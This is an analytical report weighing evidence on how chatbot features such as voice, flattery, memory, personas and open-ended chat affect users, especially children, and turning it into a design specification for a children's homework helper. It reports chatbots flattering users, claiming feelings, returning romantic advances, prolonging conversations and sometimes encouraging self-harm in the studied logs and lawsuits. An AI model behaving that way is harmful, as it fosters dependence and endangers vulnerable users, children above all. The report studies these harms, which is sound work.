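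The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), doesn't support either conclusion. Its abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The conditions did change how people and the chatbot talked to each other, but it was people who chose to use ChatGPT more who had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

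The revised result is easier to believe because the first analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which people chose after the researchers had assigned them to a group. Adjusting for a choice that the feature can influence undoes some of the benefit of randomising. If a pleasant voice leads mildly lonely people to talk for twenty minutes a day, while only very lonely people will type for that long, the voice group will look less lonely among twenty-minute users even if the voice has made nobody less lonely.

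*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond differently to chatbots, still cites the trial for the earlier finding that mode and type of conversation influenced emotional dependence. A developer who relied on that summary might remove the wrong feature.

The trial has other limits. About 61% of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete it, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. Participants in the voice groups could also type, which made it harder to compare voice with text. On average, people were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but also socialised less. Because every group used ChatGPT, nobody can tell from the trial whether it caused either change.

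### Heavy users

This research repeatedly links heavy use with poor outcomes. Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time with ChatGPT. The heaviest users showed statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in emotional dependence. 404 Media describes a separate study that checked in with more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and linked higher chatbot use with greater loneliness.

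Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or a bereavement may increase both loneliness and chatbot use, so neither result shows that chatbots make people lonely. In the four-week trial, people's scores at the start predicted their scores at the end. Following the same people for a year helps establish which change came first, but a bereavement or a house move could still have affected both.

OpenAI's records show that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated among a small number of users. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as affection, requests for support and the chatbot's use of pet names. They compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, with heavy users, who had ranked among the feature's top 1,000 by usage on at least one day. Most of the about 6,000 heavy users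 almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but some in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Designers most need to know about these people, but they would barely affect an average over all users.

The researchers also followed the heavy users over time. Most changed little, while a few became more emotional in their conversations and others less so. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey probably missed many of the heaviest voice users, because it appeared on the website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

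The voice data show how usage records can mislead about what causes emotional attachment. In ordinary use, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. But in the trial, which assigned voice at random, the chatbot's text replies set off the classifiers more often than its spoken ones did. People probably choose voice when they already want a more personal conversation. If so, removing voice would not remove the cause of emotional use.

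In the trial, the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which suggests that these features may lead some people to talk for much longer. That tenth contained only about 98 people, and an even split would have put roughly 11 in each of the nine groups, so chance could explain the excess. But if the effect is real, an analysis that adjusts for time will hide it. A developer running its own trial should therefore treat minutes of use as an outcome, and compare the heaviest users in each group as well as the averages.

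### What a trial this size can miss

A result of "no significant effect" means the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance. Larger trials can rule out smaller effects. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary.

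Each of the three modes in Fang and colleagues' trial had about 327 people, so the formula gives a detection threshold of 0.22 standard deviations for comparing two modes. If loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the four-point scale, that would be about 0.15 points. The trial would detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations about half the time, and an effect of 0.10 about a quarter of the time. Adjusting for people's starting scores improves these odds somewhat. Comparing two of the nine small groups makes them much worse, because each group has 109 people and the threshold rises to 0.38 standard deviations.

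The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence against a large average effect of voice over four weeks of light use, but little evidence against a small one. A small effect could still matter in a product with millions of users.

Rare, severe harm is harder to trace to a feature. If a feature caused a crisis in 1 user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 981 participants would be about 9%, and one case would not prove anything. To detect a doubling of the crisis rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group. Only a large company could run that trial, and an ethics board would have good reason to object. So there will probably never be a trial showing whether a companion persona raises the risk of suicide, and developers will have to decide without one.

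### A chatbot that gives hints

Trials work better for common effects that appear quickly, such as effects on learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (PNAS, 2025), Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a GPT-4 chatbot on nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a tutor version that gave hints and withheld the answers, or with only books and notes. The students later sat an exam without AI.

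During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practiced without AI. Many students had apparently asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers, so they got less practice at solving the problems.

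This is the most useful result for the developer of the reading and mathematics helper, because it compares a general chatbot with a more limited one, and the participants were minors. However, the tutor version's prompt also included the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. Some of the tutor's advantage may therefore come from better information, and a developer who copied only the rule against giving answers might get a smaller benefit. The tutor also prevented a loss on the exam but did not produce a gain. Its students had done far better during practice, so a developer who judged the product by those scores would have greatly overrated it.

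The trial measured only learning, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that just gives hints is less likely to become a child's confidant.

### Sycophancy, memory and humanlike cues

Researchers have found clearer effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, than of voice. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the persuasion researcher Tappin describes a recent study in Science in which people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. But in one of the experiments, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference could therefore come from the flattery, the criticism, or both.

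Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. For the neutral version, a second pass removed any flattery from each reply. People in the chatbot groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because flattery could do the most damage there.

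People who used the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with about 340 people in each group can barely detect effects that small, and effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates. People did not spend less time with others, and the researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt other humans understood them.

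Letting users choose a less flattering style is unlikely to protect a ten-year-old if adults prefer a sycophantic chatbot. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but they did not rate its advice as more useful.

The same research provides indirect evidence about memory. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, yet people who used the sycophantic one felt better understood as the weeks went by. So a chatbot can make users feel increasingly understood without memory. Memory may still strengthen the feeling, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspect, but removing memory and leaving the flattery would solve only part of the problem. To measure memory's effect, researchers would have to randomly turn it on or off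 and keep everything else the same.

Humanlike cues have the weakest trial evidence. The closest test is Fang and colleagues' trial, which compared a chatbot voice with an engaging manner to one with a neutral manner and found no significant difference in outcomes. Both versions spoke aloud in a human voice, and the participants were adults who mostly did little more than the required five minutes a day. A toy maker can therefore infer very little from this result about the effects of a teddy bear that says "I love you" to a six-year-old.

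These trials of emotional effects did not include children. Research on younger users is mostly descriptive. For example, an analysis of 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers who used Character.AI found that some moved from creative play to obsessive use and lost sleep. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites that study and says that evidence on minors is limited. It also notes that children's impulse control is still developing, which makes larger effects plausible, but designers can't determine from this which feature would cause them.

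### Conversations of people who came to harm

Trials can't capture rare disasters, so some researchers start with the people who suffered them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user's expression of suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to have feelings, and used a Gemini model to label the logs.

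More than 70% of the chatbots' messages to these people were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest.

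Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others answered a call for volunteers. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions, so every log in the sample contained them. The chatbot claimed feelings in 18 of 19 logs, but without a comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well, we can't tell whether such claims are linked to harm.

The link with long conversations has a similar problem. A person falling in love with a chatbot will write romantic messages and also keep talking, so the romantic messages may have prolonged the conversation, or the attachment may have caused both. Some of the labels are also unreliable. Agreement between the Gemini model and the human raters was moderate overall (kappa 0.566), but barely better than chance for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities (kappa 0.08).

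The logs are more useful for understanding how a spiral happens. In one case, the user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations. A determined user can therefore carry a persona between conversations even when the developer has turned off memory, if the product still has a large text field. Another participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. A permitted task such as writing fiction can therefore lead to a relationship with the chatbot if the chat around it is open-ended.

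They also show failures that can be identified without a comparison group. The users sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Replies that encourage or facilitate self-harm are wrong whether or not they change what the person does next. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The four participants who gave their details were between 30 and 55, and the study doesn't show how a child's spiral would differ.

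In its Virginia report, JCOTS lists seven features that may contribute to emotional harm: sycophancy, tactics that prolong a conversation, confident falsehoods, game-like rewards, humanlike design, obstacles to leaving, and personalisation based on long-term memory. It concedes there is little evidence of a general causal link between such features and harm. It recommends legislation anyway, because it believes that waiting for better evidence would let harm accumulate, as happened with social media. It would also consider exempting chatbots with structural limits, such as those that can't remember a conversation from one day to the next, rather than exempting whole uses such as customer service.

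That seems a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, as long as nobody mistakes the list for findings. How much evidence a developer needs also depends on how much the feature helps its users. Declarations of affection add nothing useful to a spelling helper, so the chat logs are reason enough to leave them out. Voice may be the only way a child who reads poorly can use a product, and the current evidence against it is too weak to justify removing it.

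### Features as defects in court

Families have brought a similar argument to court. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if every unit works as intended. Lawyers who sue over a chatbot therefore have a reason to complain about features, such as a persona, a missing age check or a conversation that never ends. Such a complaint looks more like a claim about a car designed without a seat belt, whereas a company sued over particular sentences can argue that it is being sued for speech.

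Megan Garcia took this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, suing the company and Google after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, the fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI persona. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury in her case will decide whether the persona or the open-ended chat was a defect.

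*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it. His parents' complaint alleges that design choices including persistent memory, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy and constant follow-up questions made him dependent. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says that ChatGPT began as his homework helper and never disengaged, even as the number of self-harm flags on his account grew tenfold. The organisation advised the family's lawyers, so its study gives the plaintiffs' account.

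Many states expect the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, because almost any product could be safer if it did less, and the law doesn't require companies to make useless products. California also allows a plaintiff to argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but when its courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, they consider, among other factors, whether a safer design was feasible. The Raines say that OpenAI already had a safer design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI's technology blocks requests for copyrighted material and that the company chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Fortune (2025) reports a related allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations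 were but did not end them.

Limited products could become evidence in such cases. Character.AI's move to Stories for under-18s suggests that a company in its position can offer a narrower product. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they may admit it if the company denies that the improvement was feasible. The plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that the alternative was safer overall. An alternative that cut off every distressed teenager in mid-conversation might reduce one risk but create another.

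The plaintiff must also prove that the defect caused the death, which OpenAI disputes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The first argument is weakened by the fact that a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still do harm in the rest of the conversation. The second raises the same difficulty as the research on heavy users, since people already at risk may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

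*Raine v. OpenAI* was still in progress in March 2026, according to an encyclopaedia article of that name. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling depended on whether a parallel case in a state court would settle the same claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), and did not address whether the design was defective. Kentucky has also sued Character.AI over what it calls deceptive and addictive design. JCOTS reports that a California case has already found two social media companies, Meta and YouTube, liable for addictive design. No comparable verdict has yet established which chatbot features are defects, so developers can't tell from the case law which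 ones to remove.

### Compared with what?

The question of what would have happened without the chatbot also comes up outside court. Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would otherwise have done, which researchers call the counterfactual.

Studies of loneliness show how much the choice of comparison matters. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes a week-long experiment in which people who talked to a chatbot were significantly less lonely afterward than a control group on four of the seven days. In a shorter experiment that Tappin describes, fifteen minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it.

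The stranger did better over a longer period. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot can apparently make someone feel better for a short time without making them less lonely after two weeks. None of these experiments compared the chatbot with time with close friends or family, which would probably be a harder test.

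The comparison also changes how to read the trials of single features. Ibrahim and colleagues' main results compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so they show what flattery adds, but not whether a lonely adult would be better off with no chatbot. This is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to remove flattery from a product it will release anyway, but not for a school deciding whether to allow the product at all, because the school needs to know what pupils would use instead.

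Removing a feature could increase the total risk to children if some of them move to a riskier product. Suppose that 100 children use a product's open-ended chat for company, and each faces one unit of risk from it. The developer removes the chat. Sixty of the children find something harmless to do, and forty move to a companion app that is three times as risky. The total risk rises from 100 units to 120, although the developer's product now causes none of it. If only twenty children moved, the total would fall to 60. With these numbers, removal reduces the total risk as long as fewer than a third of the children move to the riskier app. The developer's incident reports would improve in either case, so the developer couldn't tell from them whether the total risk had risen or fallen.

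Nobody has good figures for that share. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. He also warns that the alternatives can change as chatbots spread, because the friend someone would once have called may now be busy with a chatbot. A small company could run a modest version of this research for the reading and mathematics helper. Before the trial, the developer can ask families what their child did the last few times she was stuck on her homework, and whom or what she talked to when she was upset, then ask again after she has had the helper for a month.

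## Choosing which functions to remove and which to keep

The developer of the reading and mathematics helper can settle few design choices from the trials and chat logs alone. It has to weigh uncertain evidence of harm against each function's value to a child, so it needs to know which functions children would miss. Some of the best evidence is what young people write to each other about chatbots.

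### What young people value

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied Character.AI's young users through the company's official Discord chat server. They read 4,172 self-introductions, half from people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Of the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character. To learn why young people used the chatbots, they analysed 148 posts by self-described minors, mostly from the months before March 2025, when Character.AI still offered under-18s open-ended chat.

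Many used it to write and act out stories. They put several characters into one conversation, borrowed heroes from games and anime, and took ideas to Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. One teenager's plot grew into three books. They tended to move from character to character as their interests changed. Some also made "comfort bots" for passing troubles such as period pain, an exam or a breakup.

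Users complained that characters forgot the plot, that filters blocked ordinary fantasy violence, such as a dragon attacking a village, and that stories included romance nobody had asked for. One user's foster-father character kept trying to touch the user's 16-year-old character, who had come to him for comfort. Removing romance would therefore give many of these users what they wanted, but removing memory would spoil their stories.

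In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared young people's and parents' accounts of young people's use of AI companions, using 1,489 Reddit posts from teenagers' forums and 139 from parents' forums. They checked a language model's labels against human ones on a sample of 100 posts before using the model to label the posts.

| What the post mentions | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
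|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues think the difference depends on what parents can see. Explicit messages stand out in a chat log, and a parent may notice a child typing at two in the morning, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks like any other. A developer who consulted only parents might build a good filter for sexual content and do nothing about emotional reliance, which content filters and age checks don't address.

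Neither study describes typical children. The Discord users were unusually devoted to one product, and parents often post on Reddit because something has gone wrong. Only seven posts by parents mentioned emotional support as a benefit. The Reddit study also left out posts about using a general assistant only for tasks such as homework, so its percentages don't measure how much of children's overall use is emotional. Most of the writers in both studies were older than the helper's users, who are 9 to 12.

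### Open-ended chat, personas and romance

Whether to include open-ended chat is the most important decision, because a persona or a memory matters less in a product that never holds a free conversation. Removing open-ended chat should stop children from moving from schoolwork to confiding in the chatbot, as Adam Raine's parents say he did with ChatGPT. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Common Sense Media fact sheet, argues that children who begin with schoolwork and later turn to personal topics are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The fact sheet was part of a campaign for a New York bill, but its argument is plausible and applies directly to homework products.

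Removing open-ended chat also takes the most away from users. One teenager in the Reddit study had no family to confide in and wrote that they had only their own thoughts and ChatGPT. During an outage, another asked how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of suicide. That post is evidence of how much the chatbot mattered to the user and of the danger of relying on a service that can fail without warning. Such heavy reliance may be unusual. Blake and colleagues cite a Danish study in which 82% of the high-school students who used AI for social support did so only a couple of times a month.

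Without open-ended chat, a nine-year-old who uses the helper to practise fractions would lose much less than an isolated teenager would. Open-ended chat also produced most of the dangerous failures in the outside tests of children's chatbots. But no trial has compared children who had it with children who didn't, so the case for removing it is only moderately strong. The case would be weaker for a service that supports isolated teenagers, where designers might keep the chat and have trained staff supervise it.

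A persona gives the product a name, a character and perhaps a life story. Leaving it out should make a child less likely to treat the product as a friend she could hurt or abandon, though the trial evidence for this is thin and comes from adults. But the Discord users came for the characters, and a cartoon guide might hold a younger child's attention. The helper can keep some of that value if characters speak within the reading passages but not to the child.

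Claims to have feelings are easier to remove, because a child can learn long division without a program saying it missed her. Flattery is also easier to remove, because the helper can tell a child that her first two steps are right and her third is wrong without calling her brilliant. In a three-week trial, flattery made adults slightly less satisfied with their real social lives.

Romantic language has no use in a product for this age group, and even teenagers who like role-play object to it when it is unprompted. Romantic language may matter more to older users. One teenager in the Reddit study began to question their sexual orientation after a role-play, which some people would count as a benefit. The helper should leave out role-play as well, because a rule against romance may not be enough on its own. Some Character.AI users defined a character as a sibling, and it still became romantic,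 which Blake and colleagues attribute partly to a bias in the underlying model.

### Memory, voice and unprompted messages

Removing memory should make it harder for a child to feel that the product knows her, and it leaves fewer secrets to leak. But no trial has isolated memory's effect on attachment, and removing all of it has clear drawbacks. Google's chatbot for under-13s, for example, did not carry over a child's request for simpler language from one chat to the next. Teenagers also value being remembered, and one wrote that the AI "always remembers things and answers kindly".

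The developer can limit the helper's memory to the information it needs, which is the child's school year, the skills she has practised and where she makes mistakes. The helper can store these in fixed fields, such as "adding fractions with different denominators: 6 correct out of 10". A record with no space for free text can't hold what a child wrote about her friends, and a parent or teacher can read it in a minute.

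The case against voice is weak, and removing it could prevent a child who is blind or reads poorly from using the product. Some children may also speak more easily with a machine. In the Reddit study, one parent reported that their five-year-old, who had ADHD or autism, spoke more fluently with an AI than with other children.

Voice covers several functions, and the developer can decide on each separately. The helper could read a passage aloud in a plain voice, and it could listen to the child read and mark the words she missed. Neither function needs a spoken conversation, in which a child could talk about anything and a warm voice might encourage her to continue. The developer should keep the first two functions and leave out conversation.

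Unprompted messages include notifications and follow-up questions when a child stops replying, such as those the Bondu toy sent to a supposed six-year-old. Removing these messages should stop the product from drawing children back when they have chosen to do something else. Some young people want reminders, though. One Character.AI user wanted characters to be able to have calls with them, but wanted to switch this off for an "English teacher" character, who might say it was bedtime. In the helper's case, a parent or teacher can remind the child to practise, so the child loses very little if the helper doesn't. There is little direct evidence that chatbot notifications harm children, but the loss from removing them is so small that the developer doesn't need much.

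### Homework answers, web access and images

The best trial evidence on these functions concerns direct answers. In the Turkish trial, the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, but the one that gave only hints did not. Withholding answers can still frustrate a child who is stuck, and she may open another chatbot that gives her the answer.

The helper should therefore increase its help in stages. It can start with a hint, then show a full solution to a similar problem, and confirm the answer to the original problem after the child has made a real attempt. The developer should also supply correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, since the chatbot in the trial had both. The rule needs an exception for reading. A child who asks what "harbour" means should get a definition at once, because she needs it to understand the passage.

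Web access would let the helper find a passage on whatever interests a child, but it would also expose her to pages nobody had checked and could give the product abilities its developer never planned. No trial has tested these risks in a school product, so the case for removing web access rests mainly on reasoning. A library of several hundred passages that teachers have read would preserve most of the benefit, though it would go out of date.

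Image generation has caused serious harm elsewhere, as when pupils made fake nudes of their classmates. Ordinary software can use templates to draw the pictures mathematics needs, such as number lines and fraction bars. Photo uploads are a harder choice. Photographing a worksheet would save time because typing fractions is awkward. But the photograph might show a sibling in the background, and uploads make it easy for a child to ask for every answer on the page. The developer could leave uploads out of the first version and find out how many children give up because of the typing.

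### Understanding more than the product may discuss

A product that discusses only fractions still has to understand messages about many other subjects. A child may type that she likes football, or that she is afraid of her stepfather. Both messages are out of scope, but "Let's get back to your fractions" is a good reply only to the first. If she gets that reply to the second, she may conclude that telling someone doesn't help. Some older scripted chatbots missed disclosures because they recognised too little of what users wrote.

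The solution is to let the helper interpret any message but restrict what it can say in reply. The software reads each message along with the recent conversation and decides whether the child is doing schoolwork, chatting harmlessly or possibly in danger. It generates answers to schoolwork questions within the helper's scope, and it responds to harmless chat by guiding the child back to the exercise in a friendly way. When there is a sign of danger, the model chooses from replies that child-protection specialists wrote in advance, which come with a button for reaching a person. Because the model can't write its own reply in these cases, it can't tell a distressed child about household chemicals, as Gemini and Bondu did.

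The prepared replies need as much care as the detector. They should thank the child for speaking up, explain that the helper is a computer program and can't keep them safe, and never promise secrecy. Blake and colleagues criticise the common practice of blocking the conversation and showing a general helpline number, arguing that it has little evidence behind it and that some users deliberately get around it. They recommend designing the route to human help together with young people. A small developer could do this by asking a dozen children which button they would press.

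False alarms will greatly outnumber real disclosures. Suppose children complete 100,000 sessions a month and 20 of them contain a disclosure. A detector that catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions would produce 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in fifty would be real. The immediate reply therefore has to be harmless to a child who was only writing a sad story. The developer should pay a trained person to read the exchange before anyone contacts the family.

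The family may also be the wrong people to contact. An automatic message to the stepfather's phone could put the child in greater danger. In class, the alert should go to the staff member responsible for child protection. At home, the helper could offer a children's helpline and suggest an adult outside the household. Detection is still needed when parents read the logs, since Berkane and colleagues found that parents most often missed emotional conversations.

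### Laws that already decide some of this

New York and California have recently written some of these choices into law. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve American states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Legislators disagree about which products to cover, and a homework helper is a borderline case.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the law on chatbot features on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language, through writing or sound, and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes systems that are not companions in the usual sense. The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version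 in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objecting that the definition included tutoring tools and reading-comprehension applications. The final wording still seems to include them.

The law bans twelve features for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, deceive minors about being a machine, or imply a personal relationship with the user. It may not flatter, offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals. It may not ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions, or put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. The law also bans sexually explicit material, and a chatbot may not promote or facilitate self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or encourage a child to keep secrets or avoid professional help. Another provision restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions, and the last lets the attorney general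 add other features that simulate companionship to the list. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Some of these rules affect even a cautious homework product. The ban on implied relationships extends to professional relationships and authority figures, so the helper should probably not call itself a tutor or a teacher. A stored note that a child once mentioned self-harm could make later answers safer, but the rules bar the helper from using information about her well-being in a later session. It could instead pass the concern to a responsible adult and keep it out of the model's input. The law also conflicts with some of Blake and colleagues' proposals, such as checking a young person's mood at the start of a conversation, which looks like an unsolicited question about emotions.

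New York exempts certain tools, including those that only provide "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Education isn't on the list, and it is unclear whether help with reading counts as any of these. The condition also conflicts with child protection because, on a strict reading, a helper that answers a disclosure is responding outside its purpose. The developer would be safer complying with all twelve bans than relying on the exemption. Courts or regulations will have to decide "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", a question the policy analyst Justine Gluck raises in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

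New York banned AI chatbot toys entirely. The five-year ban, which Governor Hochul signed on 24 November 2026, applies to talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). She said some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) makes it illegal to manufacture or sell a children's toy with an embedded AI companion, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. The ban starts 90 days after signing, in late February 2027.

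The toy ban uses an older and narrower definition of a companion. The Business Council of New York State summarizes it as involving retained data, unsolicited emotional questions and ongoing personal dialogue. If a product must have all three, a talking bear with no memory might remain legal. The helper would probably fall outside this definition even if the developer put it inside a plush toy, but the features law would still apply.

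Before SB 1119, California considered a broader restriction, AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions that the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He signed SB 1119 in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the law's text.

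SB 1119 relies more on default settings. For children, operators must turn off memory between conversations and push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The rules on memory are somewhat looser for users aged 16 and over. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulating romance, claiming to have emotions and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. They must assess risks to children before release and submit to independent audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

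California's law fits the helper better than New York's in several ways. Its definition of memory excludes preferences, such as educational settings, and information needed for a child's safety. Its ban on flattery covers only praise that is excessive for the context. It expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator doesn't have to tell a parent when doing so could put the child in serious danger.

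California's definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on whether the product can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. There is a good argument that a helper with no persona, no personal memory and no open-ended chat can't, so California may treat it as a tool even though New York treats it as a companion.

New York and California had already required operators of companion chatbots to recognise some signs of danger. New York's 2025 law requires them to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* summarises a similar rule in California.

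The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for AI companions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could therefore cover a spelling program that pressured children into buying things, but might not cover a companion that harmed nobody.

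The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, but not from written text. A European version of the helper should therefore not judge from a pupil's voice whether she is frustrated. In addition, the Act classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes in schools as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The helper may fall into this category if a school uses its records to decide what each child studies next.

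### The specification

The developer can now record its decisions in a table. The last column rates the evidence for each decision, which is sometimes weak even where the decision is easy. The developer should also note what evidence would change each decision. For example, the decision on voice should change if a trial found that spoken conversation helped poor readers without increasing attachment.

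| Function | Decision | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | Remove; allow short answers and questions about the current exercise | Schoolwork can drift into confidences, and long conversations are harder to keep safe | Moderate: product tests and individual cases, but no trial with children |
| Persona and claims of feeling | Remove; characters appear only in reading passages | May encourage attachment and adds little to a lesson | Weak, but removal costs little |
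| Flattery | Remove; comment only on the work | Children need accurate feedback | Moderate: small effects in trials with adults |
| Romantic language and role-play | Remove | No use at ages 9 to 12, and teenagers report unwanted advances | Moderate: many user reports, no trial |
| Memory | Keep school year and skills in fixed fields; store no conversations for the model to use | Lessons need continuity but not personal details | Weak: no trial isolates memory |
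| Voice | Keep reading aloud and checking the child's reading; no spoken conversation | Some children can't use the product without it | Weak evidence of harm, and none from trials with children |
| Unprompted messages | Remove | Adults can remind the child | Weak, but removal costs little |
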